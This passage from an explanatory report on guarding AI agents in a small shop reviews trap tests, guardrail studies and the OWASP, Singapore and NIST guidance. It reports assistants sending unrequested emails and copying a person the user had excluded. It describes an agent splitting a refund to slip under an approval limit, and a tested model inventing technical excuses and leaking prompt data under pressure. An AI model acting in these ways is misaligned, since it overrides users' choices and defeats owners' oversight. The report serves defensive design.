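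Two of the traps show that the harness prevented some mistakes on its own but needed the guardrails to prevent others. In the first, a building manager asked the assistant to email a moving company, though the user had never requested this. All three base models sent the email every time. Fo's harness asked the user first, even with the guardrails off. In the second, the user had told the assistant never to copy his wife, Noor, on emails to vendors. With the guardrails off, the harness wrote this rule on her contact card but still copied her in all three runs. With the guardrails on, the assistant left her off every time.

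The guardrails also caused a problem that these percentages don't measure. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail the user had asked to share, such as his travel dates or a property's address. These removals didn't change any grades, although they sometimes left the recipient without necessary information. A control can therefore pass because the email was sent, even if the email is less useful. The shop's own tests should check both that the message was sent and that it still includes the delivery address.

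Some situations had no guardrail. For example, when the user had handed over an email thread, Fo accepted meetings on the user's behalf as readily as with the guardrails off. The test used invented people and businesses, and the simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, so the researchers excluded 32 runs. They hadn't yet measured how well the grading model agreed with human graders. Wajo calls the share of trap runs without a violation the "trust rate", but this measures the assistant's behavior, and the test didn't ask anyone whether they would rely on Fo.

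### What a blocked agent does next

After a guardrail blocks an agent, the agent still has a task to finish and a user waiting for an answer. Owners usually want it to find a permitted way to continue or ask someone, but it may instead look for a way around the block or give the user a false account of what happened.

The LeanGuard tests showed that a useful error message makes a permitted retry more likely. But a retry can also defeat the purpose of the rule. If the shop's guardrail holds an $80 refund for staff, the agent could issue two $40 refunds instead, perhaps only to help the customer. Both would pass the check, because each is below the $50 limit and their total is well below the daily cap.

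Fo usually asked the user after a guardrail held a message. According to Olieslagers and colleagues, the assistant with guardrails still decided to send much the same unrequested emails as the one without them. The guardrails helped by holding those emails until the user could refuse. This added few questions, because the harness without guardrails already asked often.

The evidence on false accounts comes from an artificial test of one older model, GPT-4o. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) gave a bank's agent a task that its workflow made impossible, such as helping with a bill without access to the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then took away the agent's options for responding honestly, one after another, by removing the data, telling it to stay in character, keeping it from citing company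 policy, and finally forbidding it to take back earlier claims.

At the four lowest of nine pressure levels, the agent still had honest ways out, and it invented no excuses in 360 turns of conversation. However, it revealed data from its own prompt 62 times, which could have been a serious failure in a real bank. At two of the higher levels, it made up technical problems in six of eight long sessions. In a separate run at one of those levels, it blamed a slow "hand-off" to a billing module that its prompt didn't mention.

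The researchers call this constraint-evasive fabrication and describe it as spontaneous. "Spontaneous" is somewhat overstated, because they had allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and had hinted at this kind of excuse. But with the same permission and hints, the agent fabricated nothing while it had an honest alternative, so removing that alternative probably mattered. The behaviour of an agent playing a compliance officer lends this some support. At the level where the other four agents began to fabricate, it could still say that it wasn't authorised to comment, and it invented nothing.

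Rodríguez and colleagues also tried giving the agent the correct billing data partway through. The agent used the data if it hadn't yet invented anything, but ignored the data if it had already made several false statements. They ran each of these tests only once. The conversations were long and the instructions were designed to conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents misreport a block in normal use.

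It does give the shop a good reason to check its instructions for conflicts. Suppose the prompt tells the agent always to solve the customer's problem, never to mention internal rules and never to pass the customer to a person. If the payment service then fails, the agent has no honest answer that follows all three instructions. The owners can avoid this by letting the agent write "I can't complete this refund, so I've passed it to our staff", and by making sure that the harness passes the refund on. For important outcomes, a response template can report the actual result of the call, so the customer doesn't depend on the agent's account.

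### Revising after incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, for example because a guardrail blocked it or because the agent happened to choose the right customer. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone loses money. If the owners find the two $40 refunds in their log and the customer was entitled to both, they have lost nothing, but they have learned that the approval rule doesn't work as intended. They can change it to count everything refunded on the order:

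```
if refunded_on_order + amount > 50 and staff have not approved: hold for staff
```

The second $40 refund now waits for staff, but so does a legitimate refund for a second broken item in the same order. The owners should add that case to their tests to see how often it happens. They should then rerun the old traps and controls, because fixing one rule can break another.

IMDA recommends reviewing an agent after changes to its model, tools, business setting or legal requirements, or after unusual behaviour. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as prompt refinements. This is risky advice for any protection that depends on the prompt, since agents in Qu and colleagues' hand-picked scenarios overstepped much more often when the prompt lacked a section stating the user's limits. Once tests exist, rerunning them after every prompt change takes little work.

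The owners also need to decide what happens when a protection fails. IMDA advises denying an action by default if the approval system is down or no approval policy covers the action. In the shop, an $80 refund would then wait overnight if no staff were available. That delay is acceptable for a refund, but if an agent's job is to shut down overheating machinery, the owners might need to allow the shutdown by default.

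### What OWASP, Singapore and NIST add

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks, including hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, excessive privileges, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one system to the next. The list is useful for the first two steps of the procedure. For example, the entry on poisoned memory might lead the shop's owners to ask whether the agent saves text from order notes and reads it again when serving other customers.

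Another entry covers agents whose polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions. The shop can reduce that risk by showing staff the original order next to the refund request, so they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped develop the list. Their agreement is good evidence that these risks deserve attention, but it doesn't show how often each one occurs in a particular agent. The categories can also distract from the most practical fix. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as an example of "rogue agents", alongside concealment and self-directed action, but it is more useful for a developer to know that no software enforced the freeze and that the test and live data shared a database.

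OWASP also recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent may need access to the refund tool without needing the freedom to decide how many orders to refund.

Singapore launched the first version of its framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework also recommends monitoring the people who approve actions, such as by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject a request. A low rejection rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, so the shop could test them with an occasional fake refund request that they should reject.

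The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative aims for "industry-led technical standards and protocols that build public trust in AI agents", according to a NIST release quoted in OODA Loop's *NIST agentic AI initiative looks to get handle on security*. The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative's topics include identity and permissions, cooperation between different vendors' agents, and testing, and expects it may lead to later guidance. Identity standards could eventually help a payment service recognise which agent is asking for a refund and on whose behalf, but the shop would still have to decide how large a refund the agent should be able to issue.

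### Where the rating remains a judgement

Some ratings follow from facts, such as the maximum refund or whether a deleted account can be restored, but others depend on what a person considers harmful. A leaked home address may be a minor annoyance for one customer and a danger for another who is hiding from a violent former partner. The shop usually can't know which customer it is dealing with.

Reversibility can be just as hard to rate. Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier because it regards everything there as fully reversible, but it puts permission changes in its highest. An administrator can revoke access in seconds, but the person may already have read salary records by then. The right tier for a request depends on what the access exposes, and someone has to decide which kinds of access belong in each tier.

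Adding up scores doesn't remove the judgement. Suppose the owners rate each factor from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk).

| Action | Loss | Irreversibility | Visibility | Exposure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $50 or less | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Account deletion with a recoverable copy | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

This total ranks a $50 refund as riskier than deleting a customer's account. The owners could give the size of the loss more weight, but they would probably choose a weight that produces the ranking they already believed in. The separate ratings are more useful than the total because the owners can match each one to a different protection: a cap for large losses, a delay for irreversible actions, a preview for visible ones, and a check on incoming text for exposed ones.

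IMDA leaves the organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That works reasonably well for refunds, because the shop pays for its own mistakes. When an address leaks, the customer bears most of the harm, so the owners should accept less risk than their own expected losses would suggest.
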